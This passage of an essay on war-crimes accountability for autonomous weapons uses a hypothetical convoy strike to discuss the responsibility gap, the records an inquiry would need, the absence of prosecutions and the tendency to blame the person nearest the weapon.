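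Governments may not accept this, because they disagree about whether an unintended strike on civilians breaches the rule of distinction. The state in the convoy case could therefore call the strike a tragic accident. Claims also usually come from another state that has suffered an injury. Failing to train the major might breach an obligation too, but Bo and colleagues note that states rarely pursue such failures unless a more serious violation follows. Some armies help the families with *ex gratia* payments, without admitting any legal duty to pay.

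Compensation comes out of public funds, so it may make a ministry more careful about buying a weapon that nobody has tested in winter, but it will have little influence on a major who has half an hour to act.

### How large the responsibility gap is

In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes a responsibility gap in which an algorithm, or a person relying on one, carries out the forbidden act and no human has the guilty mind that the crime requires. A soldier who knowingly shot at a protected convoy would be a war criminal, but if autonomous munitions did the same damage, there might be no criminal.

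Prosecutors could look further back, to the developers, but many teams may have worked on the software, some of them before the war began. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who skipped the winter tests to meet a deadline did not have that purpose.

West calls the worry about a responsibility gap "overblown". Civilian deaths do not always mean that someone has committed a crime, whatever the weapon, and many people are involved in making and using any weapon. West would ask whether the commander reasonably understood how the weapon works, whether the commander authorised it for its intended use and in line with the law, and whether the commander did what the law requires if the weapon went wrong. This is how West interprets the "appropriate care" that US policy requires. If any answer is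 no and a war crime follows, West holds the commander liable.

These are good questions for a disciplinary board, but they don't close the responsibility gap because they apply only once there has been a war crime. The major who never opened the manual fails West's test of understanding but has committed no war crime under either treaty.

Heller replies that the gap already exists. A soldier who honestly mistakes a lorry for a tank commits no crime, and neither does someone who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, answers that states should not accept the existing gap as a fact of war. Bo cites research by Hathaway and Khan on how responsibility disappears in an ordinary air strike. The analyst feels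 pressure to give a low casualty estimate, the commander trusts the estimate, and both can believe that the fault lies elsewhere, a problem that software adds to by involving more people and providing more excuses.

Bo and colleagues find existing law clear enough on deliberate attacks but unclear on risk-taking and negligence. They want states to specify what each person involved must know and do. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules that go beyond individual intent.

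The responsibility gap is real, but narrower than its name suggests. Anyone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon against civilians commits a crime, just as they would with a rifle. Cases in which a commander took a risk or did not look are harder, and autonomous weapons will probably produce more of them, because the person who launches the weapon never sees the target. A prosecutor can ask a rifleman what he saw, but has to judge the commander by what an officer in that position should have expected. Bo thinks the law of war crimes will have to move towards tests of this kind.

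West expects a different gap, in which responsible commanders are reluctant to use weapons for which they may be criminally liable. That would mean deterrence works, perhaps too well. West proposes making the weapons more predictable and improving training and discipline, so that commanders have good reason to be confident.

### What an inquiry would need

An inquiry into the convoy would have to reconstruct both the strike and the decision that led to it.

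| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Settings, software version and target profile | What the major sent the munitions to strike, and where |
| Sensor images and match scores | Whether the software took the convoy for army lorries, and how good a match it reported |
| Test report, legal review and manual | Whether anyone knew how the munitions behave in snow |
| Training file | Whether the major had learned about that limit |
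| Orders and messages, with times | Who set the deadline, and whether the major objected |
| Weather, traffic and intelligence reports | What the staff could have known about the convoy |
| Earlier incident reports | Whether the same error had happened before |

Some governments expect autonomous weapons to make it easier to hold someone responsible for a bad advance decision. The United Kingdom told the Geneva group in 2018 that automatic recording might improve accountability, and that records should show who decided to field a system and why they thought it suitable. Bo and colleagues compare such records to an aircraft's flight recorder.

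A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, and any images it has not transmitted are lost. Jamming may prevent transmission. Records from before the launch are safer because they stay at headquarters, and they are the ones that show whether the advance decision was sound.

With machine-learning software, the logs may show the inputs and outputs but not why the software produced those outputs. Miller thinks armies will need software that can explain its results, and that without it they may have to restrict the weapon severely or give it up. If the images survive, investigators could still test an opaque system much as Shaya did, by removing the snow or the lorries from them and running the software again.

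Obtaining the records may be the harder problem. States decide how to investigate and seldom publish the details. Outside investigators usually depend on the state's cooperation, unless the UN Security Council has given them binding authority. Critics also say that internal investigators trust military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident as isolated.

For these reasons, Bo and colleagues recommend routine administrative investigations, which don't require suspicion of a war crime and can examine how a whole organisation works. Investigators could ask why the brigade had a summer-tested weapon in January. Witnesses might also answer more frankly than in a criminal investigation, provided they know which kind of investigation it is.

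### Prosecutions and inquiries so far

Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. No prosecution or disciplinary case over an autonomous function seems to have become public since then, though armies often keep disciplinary cases private. The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 remain the closest published precedents.

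*The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone, which suggests that nobody was steering it. Software that looks for propane tanks is good evidence that somebody wanted to hit them, and some officials told Bo and colleagues that programming of this kind will make intent easier to trace. But investigators cannot tell from the wreckage who picked the petrol station or approved the flight, and those people are presumably out of Ukraine's reach.

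A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, has also raised questions about AI. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This is an outsider's opinion rather than an inquiry's finding, and it does not establish that any software chose the school.

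### Blame for the person nearest the weapon

Because there are no war-crimes cases to study, Bo looks at aviation. Research on some air accidents found that automation took over more and more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Investigators blamed the nearest human for the failings of a system that its makers had presented as foolproof. Some accidents with self-driving cars followed the same pattern.

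In the convoy case, the person most directly involved might be a sergeant who pressed the launch key on the major's order. The brigade commander who set the deadline and the officials who bought the weapon without a winter test were much less directly involved. Blaming mainly the sergeant would resemble Iran's explanation for the loss of flight 752, which largely blamed one missile operator. Canada's investigators objected to that explanation.

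When many people share the blame for a decision, each can feel only slightly responsible. Bo and colleagues recommend that states specify in advance who must do what. They mention that states could reserve the power to authorise an autonomous weapon for a higher level of command, where staff are more likely to have the test reports and the standing to refuse a deadline.

Devitt's advance control directive could help assign responsibility if several people signed it, each for a particular decision. The head of testing would sign for the list of conditions covered, the brigade commander for the deadline, and the major for the area and the time of launch. If only the major signed it, the directive would mainly make it easy for the army to blame the major.
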